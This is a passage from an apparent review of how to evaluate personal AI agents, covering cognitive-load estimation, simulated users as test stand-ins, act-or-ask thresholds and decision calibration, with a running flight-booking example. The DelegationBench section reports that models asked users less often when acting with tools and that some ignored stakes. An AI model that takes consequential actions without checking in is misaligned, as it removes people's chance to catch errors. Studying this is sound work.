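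Estimates can also fail in new sessions, because sensors shift and the same person may be tired or stressed on another day. In sessions held out from training, one model in the review distinguished rest, low load and high load correctly 59% of the time, and its errors were mostly between low and high load. New tasks are harder still. When a model trained on a memory game was applied to a flight simulation, its estimates were unrelated to the simulation's difficulty. The exceptions tend to involve tasks with similar demands. One model reached 89% across a memory task and an arithmetic task, but the arithmetic also required memory, and people rated the levels of the two tasks as about equally demanding. Developers who want to run all these tests on the same people can use the recordings published in *Open multi-session and multi-task EEG cognitive Dataset* (Hinss, Jahanpour and colleagues,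 2023), which cover 29 participants over three sessions and four tasks.

### Delay

An accurate estimate can come too late to be useful. One study in the review reached 92% accuracy for new people partly by using three and a half minutes of EEG for each estimate. (Events also came 24 times as often in its hard level as in its easy one.) If Marta has a two-minute break between calls, that system would detect it only after it had ended. Smoothing the output to remove glitches adds more delay.

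Testers can measure the delay in an estimate of cognitive load by changing the task's difficulty at known times and recording how long the estimate takes to respond, both when difficulty rises and when it falls. A signal that predicts load well can still be too slow for live use. Liu and colleagues found that the number of peaks in skin conductance predicted load well in recorded data, but they left it out of their live system because detecting the peaks took too long.

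### Systems that act on the estimate

Liu and colleagues then tested whether acting on the estimate helps. Thirty-two people answered multiple-choice questions while a system monitored their mouse movements and skin conductance. When the estimated load passed a threshold, a pop-up offered an explanation from a language model. The system adjusted the threshold after each question. For example, it offered help sooner if the person had answered incorrectly without being offered help, and later if they had declined help and answered correctly. For comparison, everyone also did one block of 20 questions with random adjustments and one with the adjustments reversed.

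| Threshold adjustments | Correct answers | Offers per 20 questions | Offers accepted | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the rule | 62% | 14.0 | 68% | 2.66 |
| Random | 55% | 11.2 | 44% | 3.19 |
| Reversed | 51% | 11.5 | 39% | 3.22 |

People gave the best answers and reported the least effort under the rule. They scored 62%, compared with 41% in an opening block without help, which is the paper's headline improvement of 21 percentage points. Comparing the rule with random adjustments better measures the effect of timing, and that difference is seven points. Some of it may still come from the number of explanations, because people accepted about ten under the rule and seven under random adjustments.

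The sensors' contribution is also unclear. The rule used whether each answer was correct, but an assistant in Marta's inbox has no answer key. The estimator also had advance information about which questions were difficult. Even with this information, only 61% of the system's judgments about whether people wanted help were correct. A useful further comparison would keep the rule but feed it another participant's sensor data. If people did just as well, the sensors would be adding nothing.

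A simpler approach is to wait for natural breaks in the work. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) tested a programming assistant that stepped in after events such as running the program or changing several lines. Of 398 interventions, programmers engaged with 53%, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. They engaged most often, 73% of the time, after changing several lines. They ignored about half of the messages sent when they completed a block of code, but many of these only confirmed that the code was finished and asked if they needed anything else, so better timing would not have made them worth reading.

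*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* describes a simulator that shows air traffic controllers only critical alerts when their EEG indicates high load. A false reading of high load hides information from a controller who had time to use it, whereas an unneeded pop-up requires only one click from a survey participant. The simulator's estimate therefore needs to be more accurate than the one used to trigger the pop-up, and testers should count missed alerts as well as measure workload.

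### Why the measures disagree

Suppose Marta gives a flawless presentation with her heart pounding and afterwards rates the workload at 40 on a questionnaire. Her performance suggests low load, her heart rate suggests high load and her rating falls in between. All three may be accurate, because the first measures the result, the second her body's response and the third her experience.

Hart regards such disagreements as the reason for asking people. People can perform well under an unacceptable burden, and watching a screen on which nothing happens can be exhausting. If workload means the burden on the person, that person is best placed to report it. Khan and colleagues object that ratings interrupt the task, depend on memory and vary with how people use the scale. NASA's manual describes two simulations in which ratings that people gave while watching a replay agreed closely with those they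 had given during the task, which partly answers the objection about memory. But ratings collected after a task can't help an agent that needs a new estimate every ten seconds during it.

Physiological measures can be taken continuously without requiring the person to do anything. But stronger theta waves can indicate drowsiness as well as effort, so the same reading may call for opposite responses. Physiological models also need labels to learn from, and Wong and colleagues, like many others, used self-reported ratings from the NASA-TLX. There is little reason to consider a model more objective than the ratings it was trained to reproduce.

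Errors often appear only after a person has used up their spare mental capacity, when it is too late to reduce the load. This weakens the case for performance measures even in a cockpit, where errors are what everyone is trying to prevent.

The agent's planned action can determine which criterion to use. If the agent will decide when to send notifications, testers can measure how long people take to return to work after one, how many mistakes they then make, and whether they say it came at a bad moment. The NASA-TLX is better suited to comparing two versions of a long booking process. If the agent will take over part of a job, errors should count most, including any of the agent's that the person fails to catch.

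### When less effort is worse

An assistant could bring Marta's load close to zero by buying the flight without telling her. She would report very little effort but still miss lunch with J. People can also enjoy effort. Someone planning a honeymoon, for example, may want to spend three evenings comparing hotels. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the best-timed help both lowered effort and improved ratings of the system, but few participants would have minded doing less, since they were answering quiz questions for a flat fee.

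Supervision suffers most clearly when the supervisor has too little to do. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes how operators who mostly watch an automated system become inattentive, lose track of the situation and lose their skills. Its remedy is to measure vigilance with EEG and eye tracking and adjust the level of automation accordingly. An agent built only to minimise cognitive load would push its user towards these problems.

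Comments from Liu and colleagues' participants hint at this. One said of an easier block, "I was chilling because I knew the AI would help me anyway." Others kept waiting for help that never came. That attitude loses a few points on a quiz, but a person who approves an agent's purchases with it is no longer checking them. Testers can measure whether people are still checking by mixing in some wrong proposals, such as a flight on the wrong day, and counting how many of them people reject. If people report less load but also catch fewer wrong proposals, the agent has reduced their load by making them supervise less carefully.

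## Whether simulated users can stand in for people in the tests

Every test so far has needed people, who cost money and answer slowly, so many developers first try their agents on simulated users. A simulated user is a language model that plays a user. Unlike a digital twin, it need not correspond to anyone real. To test Marta's assistant, a developer might tell the model to play a traveller who is flying to a meeting, hates tight connections and can spend $300. The model exchanges messages with the assistant and then rates it. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which compared simulated users with real ones, reported that a maths tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a person and about nine cents with the best simulator. At that price, a developer can run thousands of conversations before any traveller risks money on a flight.

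The model simulates both what the user writes and when, and how the user judges the agent. It can do one well and the other badly. For example, a simulated traveller might write just like a real one but give five stars for the wrong flight. Another might give realistic ratings but mention lunch with J. in its first message, so the assistant never has to ask.

Each role therefore needs its own validation. To check behaviour, testers compare simulated conversations with ones that people had with the same agent on the same task. To check judgements, they have the model and the person rate the same conversation. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that explain hospital discharge instructions, runs the two checks separately. Two emergency physicians talked to 48 simulated patients and rated how well each matched its assigned personality, education and memory. The researchers also compared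 the AI judge's scores with physicians' annotations. Both checks measure agreement with doctors, who may be wrong about how patients behave.

### Putting people in the simulator's place

The most direct test is to replace a benchmark's simulated users with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. Each τ-bench task gives the user a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent can look up and change records but must follow company policy, and at the end a program checks whether the database is in the expected state.

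The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers. Three separate groups each covered all 165 airline and retail tasks, and everyone filled in a survey after the conversation. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

To compare the models with people, Zhou and colleagues created the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of its six components describe behaviour: communication style, how users give information, how they ask for or express clarification, and how they react to errors. Each component averages several measures, such as the share of messages containing a politeness marker. If a measure is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

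$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages, while people used them in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

The fifth component compares outcomes. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people. They call this average the expected calibration error, or ECE. The last component uses the mean absolute error (MAE) between the model's survey answers and people's, as a share of the scale. The index is the plain average:

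$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + 100(1-\text{MAE})}{6}$$

The table shows the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, beside two others. The first column compares the groups of people with one another.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 30.8 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 50.8 |
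| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 80.0 |
| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 62.0 |

Communication style accounts for about two fifths of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7. Some style differences, such as how often the user types a dash, are trivial for an agent. Differences in how users give information matter more. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed only a name and ZIP code, was unsure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the user, explained the request in full sentences and finished in three. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

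The 97.4 for people's ratings looks too high. It implies that people's answers differed by an average of only 2.6% of the scale, but a one-step difference on any of the survey's questions is at least 25% of the scale. People who had separate conversations would have had to give identical answers about nine times in ten. The figure may come from comparing group averages, which differ much less than individual answers. But even if people scored no better than DeepSeek-V3.1 on this component, their index would still be about 89.

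The index also compares groups, so a high score would not show that a simulator predicts any individual. Suppose half the customers are polite in every message and the other half never are. A simulator that is polite in every second message, whichever customer it plays, gets a perfect score for politeness even though no customer behaves that way. A developer who wants to know how Marta would react needs the tests for models of one person.

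### Ratings that are too kind

Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-5.1 as a judge. It rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 1.11 points on a scale with two points between "no" and "yes". Its ratings of willingness to use the agent again were also higher, by 0.83 on a five-point scale, and its overall scores were too high by 18% of the range. But it gave slightly lower ratings than people did for whether the agent had completed the task. Subtracting one constant from all its answers would therefore correct some and make others worse.

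The benchmark's automatic check could not stand in for people's judgements either. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what users care about. Some of the disagreement may come from people's mistakes. They answered right after the conversation and, like Marta at 3:31, may not have noticed that something was wrong. The benchmark also has known errors.

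A more detailed prompt did not solve the problem. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Newer models do not reliably make better simulated users. The 31 simulators included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and neither beat DeepSeek-V3.1. Scores rose with general capability among OpenAI's GPT models but not consistently in other families. Developers who switch to a more capable simulator therefore need to repeat the comparison with people.

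### Errors that cancel in the average

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) also used human participants in τ-bench, recruiting them from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to compare groups. Most groups had about 40 people. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o.

To choose the tasks, the researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o also playing the user. They picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which makes the simulation look accurate to within five percentage points.

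Level by level, the simulation was much less accurate. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks that always failed in simulation, and with only 39.0% on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Across all six levels, the average absolute gap between simulated and human success rates was 15.1 percentage points. Seshadri and colleagues call this the calibration error, and it is nearly the same measure as the fifth component of the User-Sim Index.

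Some of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. A task that failed all five runs would probably succeed occasionally if run more times. If tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, those with no successes in five runs would succeed about 14% of the time on average, and those with three successes about 57%. That could explain almost half of the underestimate on the hardest tasks, but very little of the 21-point overestimate on the moderate ones.

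The error also depended on who was using the agent. The researchers compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
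| Same dialect, aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two dialect groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. Differences between countries could be due to chance. The third row covers only 22 people, but the agent completed about a third of their tasks, while the simulation implied it would complete half. A company that relied on the simulated average would miss this gap, and if its agent could spend money, customers in this group would pay for more of its mistakes.

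Changing the simulator also changed the result. With the same GPT-4o agent on all 115 retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. If two companies test their agents with different simulators, a nine-point difference between their results may come entirely from the simulators.

### The best results for simulation

The strongest evidence for simulated users comes from SimulatorArena. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine AI assistants on maths problems or on documents such as emails and blog posts. After each conversation, the person rated the assistant from 1 to 10. The researchers then had GPT-4o simulate each user and rate the assistant it talked to.

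They also tested GPT-4o separately as a judge by having it rate the conversations that people had had. Its average scores for 27 groups of conversations, such as all those in which one assistant helped with the hardest problems, correlated with people's average scores at 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents. GPT-4o could therefore rank groups of real conversations quite well.

When GPT-4o also wrote the user's messages, the correlations fell to 0.61 and 0.55. Adding a profile of the user raised them to 0.77 and 0.70. The profile included details such as the length of the person's messages, how often they asked for clarification and, for documents, which tone they preferred. The table compares simulators with and without profiles at three levels of averaging.

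| Task and simulator | Single conversations | 27 groups | Nine assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no profile | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Maths, with profile | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Documents, no profile | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Documents, with profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The first column matters for predicting how satisfied one person will be, and its results are weak even with a profile, partly because human ratings are noisy. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed 78.5% of the time.

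The last column shows whether simulation can rank assistants. For maths it could, with or without profiles. For documents it mostly could not, because people gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.4 and 8.9, and there was little real difference to detect. One assistant was clearly worse, at 5.9, and simulated users do find assistants like that. (An ordinary correlation, which gives such an outlier more weight than a comparison of ranks does, was 0.93.)

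The profiles may also have given the simulator some information about the rating, because Dou and colleagues extracted each one from the conversation that the simulator then had to reproduce. The profile for maths, for example, describes how the user expressed frustration or enthusiasm, and a bad tutor may have caused the frustration. A developer testing a new assistant has no conversation with it to draw on, so a fairer test would take the profile from one conversation and predict the person's rating of another.

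Another promising approach is to train a model specifically to play users, since ordinary chatbots learn to be helpful and articulate, unlike many customers. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the developers of UserLM reversed the roles in 384,000 existing conversations so that the model learned to write the human's side. Yet UserLM scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, and the other three specialised models scored between 46.9 and 67.2. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent failed more often with all four models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. At least three of the four have only seven or eight billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of what a large model could learn from the same conversations.

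### Thirty scores that nobody's user gave

The evaluation of ToM-SWE, the coding agent with a second agent that models its user, also relied on a simulated judge. GPT-5 played developers with 15 different profiles, which the researchers had derived from real coding sessions, and gave satisfaction scores. Zhou and colleagues, whose study has the same lead author as the τ-bench comparison, report that these scores correlated at 0.86 with human evaluation.

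For the human evaluation, reviewers manually checked 30 randomly chosen scores. The correlation was 0.86, and with 30 cases the true value probably lies between about 0.72 and 0.93. The main problem is less the small sample than that the developers behind the profiles never saw the sessions, which took place between an agent and GPT-5. The reviewers were judging how satisfied a developer with a given profile ought to be after a given session. Their agreement with the scores therefore shows that people and a language model read a transcript in similar ways, as in the earlier example where reviewers checked satisfaction scores for coding conversations.

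In 44 sessions, the simulated developer gave a high score to an agent that had failed the task. Zhou and colleagues found that it gave those scores for systematic investigation and clear communication. Real developers might score these sessions just as highly, or they might care mostly that the bug is still there. The field study with professional developers could not settle this because it did not collect satisfaction ratings comparable to the simulated ones.

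### Confusion over discharge notes

Before sending a letter, hospitals could use simulated readers to check whether patients will understand it. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (October 2026) tested this with four real discharge summaries in *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*. They asked 99 adults from an online panel to imagine being the patient, read three of the summaries and answer ten questions about each. Eight questions were about information, such as whether the reader knew the names of all the medications, and two were about how clear or difficult the summary seemed. Four language models took on personas with matching education, gender and use of health care, and answered the same questions.

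All four models overestimated how easily readers would find information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the clearest case. On three summaries, it nearly always answered that it had found the facts in question, while 54% to 87% of people answered that the summary did not provide them. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model picks up medical hints that ordinary readers miss. The answer format probably contributed, because the model had to reply with a single letter, which left no way to indicate uncertainty.

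On the two questions about impressions, Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite mistake for readers without a college degree. It portrayed them as finding the summaries unclear, but for three of the four, these readers most often answered "very clear". The persona was better than real readers at finding facts, but too pessimistic about their impressions of the text. A hospital relying on it might keep a letter in which people can't find their medication and simplify one they already consider clear.

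The choice of model made a large difference. On four of the information questions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched people's most common answer 83% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 24%. None of the four models matched people's answers as closely as two random halves of the participants matched each other. Like the simulated customers, the personas varied too little. People chose the less favourable options in 23% of their answers to the impression questions about one long and difficult summary, but the two models tested in a follow-up never chose them.

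The participants were mostly young or middle-aged, and they were reading someone else's letter at a computer. A patient just out of intensive care may be in pain, exhausted or frightened, and would probably understand less. The study shows that the personas did not match the public, but it did not measure how far they are from patients. It also used only one letter of each type, so it can't reliably show which types cause the most trouble.

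### Using simulation with a human check

Simulated users are most useful for finding failures. If a simulated traveller refuses an offer and the assistant pays for it anyway, the developer has found a real fault, even if no human would have phrased the refusal that way. The simulator doesn't need to be realistic for this, and developers may learn more from one that is unusually rude, vague or changeable.

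A thousand simulated conversations without a failure are weak evidence that an agent will work well with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. Failures with people more often began when the user misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. After release, an agent that handles only precise users will meet many people who make such mistakes, so its developers need to design it to notice the mistakes and recover from them.

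Simulation can also rank versions of an agent, if people confirm the ranking on a smaller set of tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend that this set cover every domain and include both easier and harder tasks. Developers should use one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and another to evaluate it. For an assistant like Marta's, they might simulate 5,000 flight changes with each of four versions, then have 200 travellers try the best two. If the travellers prefer the version that came second in simulation, the developers should distrust the rest of the ranking too.

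Developers can estimate average satisfaction by combining human and simulated ratings through prediction-powered inference, with the simulated ratings as the predictions. The gain is small at present. In SimulatorArena, the ordinary correlation between simulated and human ratings of single conversations was about 0.40 for both tasks. With that correlation, even unlimited simulation would narrow a confidence interval by only about 8%, the same as adding 19 people for every 100 already in the test.

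A simulated user's rating cannot validate a prediction of what a real person wants. If the same language model predicts that a traveller would want the direct flight and then plays the traveller, the prediction and the rating may agree only because both reflect the model's assumptions about travellers. The developer has also usually decided in advance what the simulated traveller cares about. If the instructions state that lunch with J. is worth more than a safe connection, the test measures whether the assistant discovers this. Nobody has specified how much the lunch matters to Marta, whose calendar contains only "Lunch, J."

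## Why an accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision

Suppose testers have checked the assistant's 90% prediction with real travellers and found it exactly right, so 90 of 100 people in Marta's position want the direct flight. Whether the assistant should buy it still depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be for her, which the prediction doesn't include.

### The act-or-ask threshold

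Let $p$ be the predicted probability that Marta would approve of the purchase. If she approves, buying without asking does no harm. If she doesn't, it costs her $L$, which covers the money, the missed lunch and the annoyance. Asking costs $c$ for the interruption. Assume for now that her answer always reveals what she wants, so that the assistant then does the right thing. Buying without asking has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$, so it is better than asking when

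$$(1-p)L < c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

The act-or-ask threshold is $1 - c/L$. If an unwanted ticket is 100 times as bad as a notification, then $c = 1$, $L = 100$ and the threshold is 99%. If the predicted chance that Marta wants the ticket is 90%, buying it has an expected loss of 10, while asking has a loss of 1. The assistant should therefore ask, even though its prediction is correct and Marta will probably say yes. If a wrong song is only twice as bad as a question, the threshold is 50%, and a mediocre model is good enough.

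The assistant can also let the offer lapse without asking. If losing an offer she wanted costs Marta 50, letting it lapse has an expected cost of 45 at a probability of 90%, so asking is the best option, buying is second and letting the offer lapse is the worst. If her phone is off, the assistant can't ask, and it should buy whenever $p$ is above 100/150, or 67%. A 90% prediction therefore justifies the purchase when she is unreachable but not when she can answer.

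*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies this reasoning to robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 2 for asking about it. For a clear instruction, the penalty is 4 for refusing and 1 for asking. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot should carry it out when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19 (about 95%), refuse when that probability is below 40%, and otherwise ask. Derner points out that these penalties are preferences, not estimates. This matters for personal agents because a company that sets $L$ from the complaints it receives will set it too low for people who rarely complain.

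### What goes into the cost of asking

The simple formula treats $c$ as fixed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) divides it into the interruption, the time the person needs to answer, and the delay while the agent waits. In the paper's model, the agent can also search old records for the answer first, which has its own cost and may fail. When one person supervises several agents, each question delays the others, and the paper proves that no rule that considers each task separately is always optimal. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other averaged 18% to 31% lower costs than three common rules for when to ask.

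During Marta's presentation, $c$ might be 10 instead of 1. That would lower the threshold from 99% to 90%, putting the assistant exactly on the borderline between buying and asking. If the assistant overestimates her cognitive load, it will therefore be too willing to spend her money.

People also give wrong or useless answers. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) consider a robot that has dropped something and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. A wrong repair adds a penalty of 10, and a question adds 3. If people always answered correctly, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis has less than a 70% chance of being right. In the study, a scripted stand-in for the person gives the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, which lowers the threshold to 59%. For Marta, if a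 hurried tap on the wrong button causes a mistake with a penalty of 100 in one case in a hundred, the average penalty for asking is 2 and the threshold is 98%.

An agent can't use the same probability threshold for every action. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a fixed threshold is not guaranteed to be optimal unless the action's other attributes stay the same or the calculation accounts for them. A $40 seat upgrade and a $400 ticket need different thresholds even if the user is equally likely to want each.

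### Two models and 1,000 flight changes

Suppose a developer tests two user models on the same 1,000 flight changes, with $c = 1$ and $L = 100$. Model A correctly predicts whether the traveller wants the change in 92% of cases, and Model B in 88%. The assistant buys without asking when the predicted probability is above 99% and asks otherwise. Each model gives a probability of 99.5% in 400 cases, though not necessarily the same ones.

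| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all 1,000 cases | 920 | 880 |
| Purchases without asking | 400 | 400 |
| Unwanted purchases | 12 | 2 |
| Cost of unwanted purchases | 1,200 | 200 |
| Cost of asking in the other 600 cases | 600 | 600 |
| Total cost | 1,800 | 800 |

When Model A predicts a 99.5% chance of approval, only 97% of travellers approve. Each purchase therefore causes an average loss of 3, while asking would have caused a loss of 1. Model B's 99.5% predictions are accurate, so purchases based on them cause an average loss of 0.5. Asking about all 1,000 changes would have caused a loss of 1,000, so the assistant does better with Model B than it would by always asking, and much worse with Model A than by always asking.

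Average accuracy counts all 1,000 cases equally, but the assistant relies on the prediction in only 400 of them. In those 400 cases, Model A makes six times as many mistakes as Model B. Its higher average accuracy comes entirely from the other 600 cases, where it is right 532 times and Model B 482 times. That advantage doesn't help, because the assistant asks the travellers in those cases anyway.

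An average measure of calibration can also hide the problem. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency. Model A is off by 2.5 percentage points in 400 cases, so its error is 0.01 if it is perfectly calibrated in the other 600. If Model B is off by five points in its other 600 cases, its error is 0.03, even though those gaps don't change any decisions as long as the true frequencies stay below 99%.

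Model A would be better for choosing songs, where the agent never asks the user and all mistakes are about equally bad, because it makes 80 mistakes rather than 120.

### High agreement without attention to stakes

In many agents, a language model reads the situation and decides whether to ask the user, without calculating a threshold. Developers then check how often its decisions agree with people's. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten language models this way on 156 short scenarios, such as deleting a file from a user's Downloads folder. The scenarios included 48 matched pairs that were meant to differ in only one feature, such as how serious a mistake would be or whether the user could undo the action.

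Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the human annotators most often, in 73.4% of cases. But in all 12 pairs designed to test the effect of stakes, it acted just as often when the stakes were high as when they were low. Pochampally also wrote a three-line rule, after seeing the scenarios, that looks for certain words. The rule agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

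Twelve pairs is a small sample, and a review found that 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else. On the stakes pairs without this flaw, Claude Opus 4.8 always acted at low stakes and never at high stakes, so some models respond strongly to stakes. But all ten models stopped to ask less often when they carried out the task with tools than when they judged a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Testers therefore need to observe what the agent does, because it may be more cautious when judging a written scenario.

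Telling a model the cost of asking a question may not help it decide when to ask. Pathak and Krishna gave six open models explicit costs, and the models asked questions about as often when the cost rose fourfold. The models were small (7 to 16 billion parameters), and larger ones may do better. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs instead of the model's own confidence.

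Derner's system works similarly. It estimates the probabilities from ten sampled answers and separate scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. An ordinary calculation outside the language model then picks the action with the lowest expected penalty. On household instructions, its average penalty was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a simple prompt, a prompt that stated the penalties and an agent without a check. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In two new settings, its average penalty was significantly lower in only half of the comparisons, though never significantly higher. The separate scores mattered because the ten sampled answers often all agree. For two of six model configurations, a version that used only the samples could not distinguish near-certainty from certainty and never carried out a clear instruction.

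### Decision calibration

A developer who knows the costs can test a model's calibration for the decision itself. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call a model decision calibrated if the cost one would expect from its predictions equals the cost that actually results:

$$\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat Y\sim\hat p(X)}\big[\ell(\hat Y,\delta(\hat p(X)))\big]=\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p^*(X)}\big[\ell(Y,\delta(\hat p(X)))\big]$$

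Here $X$ is the information about a case, $\hat p$ the predicted probability, $p^*$ the true one, $\delta$ the rule that turns a prediction into an action, and $\ell$ the loss from that action given the outcome. Outcomes are drawn from $\hat p$ on the left side of the equation and from $p^*$ on the right. The equation has to hold for every loss function in a chosen set and for every rule that would be optimal under one of them.

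Model A's predictions imply two unwanted purchases in 400, for a total cost of 800, but the actual cost is 1,800. Model B's predicted and actual costs are both 800.

Zhao and colleagues prove that decision calibration gives two guarantees. The decision maker knows the average cost in advance, and choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost works at least as well as any other rule in the set. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call them "no surprises" and "no regrets". Model A provides neither, because its purchases cost 1,000 more than expected and always asking would have saved 800.

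Checking a model for every possible decision is impractical when there are many possible outcomes, because the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues show that the amount needed is manageable if the decision maker has only a limited number of actions. For one known set of costs, testers can group the test cases by the action the agent would take and compare the average prediction with the actual frequency in each group. In the cases where the assistant buys, Model A's average prediction is 99.5% and the actual frequency is 97%.

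Zhao and colleagues tested the recalibration method on a model that classified images of skin lesions into seven conditions with about 90% accuracy. A hypothetical hospital used the model's probabilities to decide whether to treat. The hospital's actual loss was usually much greater than the loss estimated from those probabilities, but the two almost matched after recalibration. In a wider test with 500 randomly generated loss functions, recalibration improved the decisions only slightly. It mostly made the estimates of the loss from those decisions more accurate.

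### The value of recalibrating

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, ask how much a decision maker loses by trusting uncalibrated predictions. Their calibration decision loss compares the actions people take on the original predictions with those they would take if somebody replaced each prediction with the actual frequency:

$$\mathrm{CDL} = \max_{U}\ \mathbb{E}\big[U(a_U(\hat q),\theta) - U(a_U(p),\theta)\big]$$

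In this formula, $p$ is the prediction, $\hat q$ is how often the event happens when the model predicts $p$, $\theta$ is the outcome, and $a_U(\cdot)$ is the best action if the probability in brackets is correct. The maximum is over every decision task with any number of actions and payoffs $U$ between 0 and 1.

In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on days when it rains 20% of the time, and 60% on days when it rains 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is 0.2, which is large. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would never change what they do. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 30% is worse off, because they carry one on days when the actual chance of rain is only 20%.

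If the calibration decision loss is zero, nobody loses anything by taking the predictions at face value, whatever their costs. Hu and Wu also show how it relates to the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2 \le \mathrm{CDL} \le 2\,\mathrm{ECE}$$

For a high-stakes agent, the upper bound still allows large losses. Model A's calibration error of 0.01 guarantees a decision loss of at most 0.02 on a scale where the worst outcome counts as 1. In the flight example, the worst outcome is a loss of 100, so miscalibration could add a loss of up to 2 per case, twice the loss from asking every time. Model A's actual loss from miscalibration is 0.8 per case. A developer relying on the calibration error alone would need an error below 0.0005 to guarantee a loss below 0.1 per case.

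Gopalan and colleagues explain that the full measure is also impossible to estimate from a finite sample, because it allows any correction of the predictions, however irregular. It becomes practical if corrections must keep the predictions in the same order. For a single agent with known losses from errors, this means checking whether a different threshold would have done better on the test cases.

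### Calibrated but uninformative, or calibrated only on average

A model can pass all of these tests and still be useless. Predicting that every traveller has an 80% chance of accepting gives a calibration decision loss of zero, but it makes the assistant ask every time. Testers therefore also need to report the total loss from the assistant's decisions and compare it with the loss from always asking.

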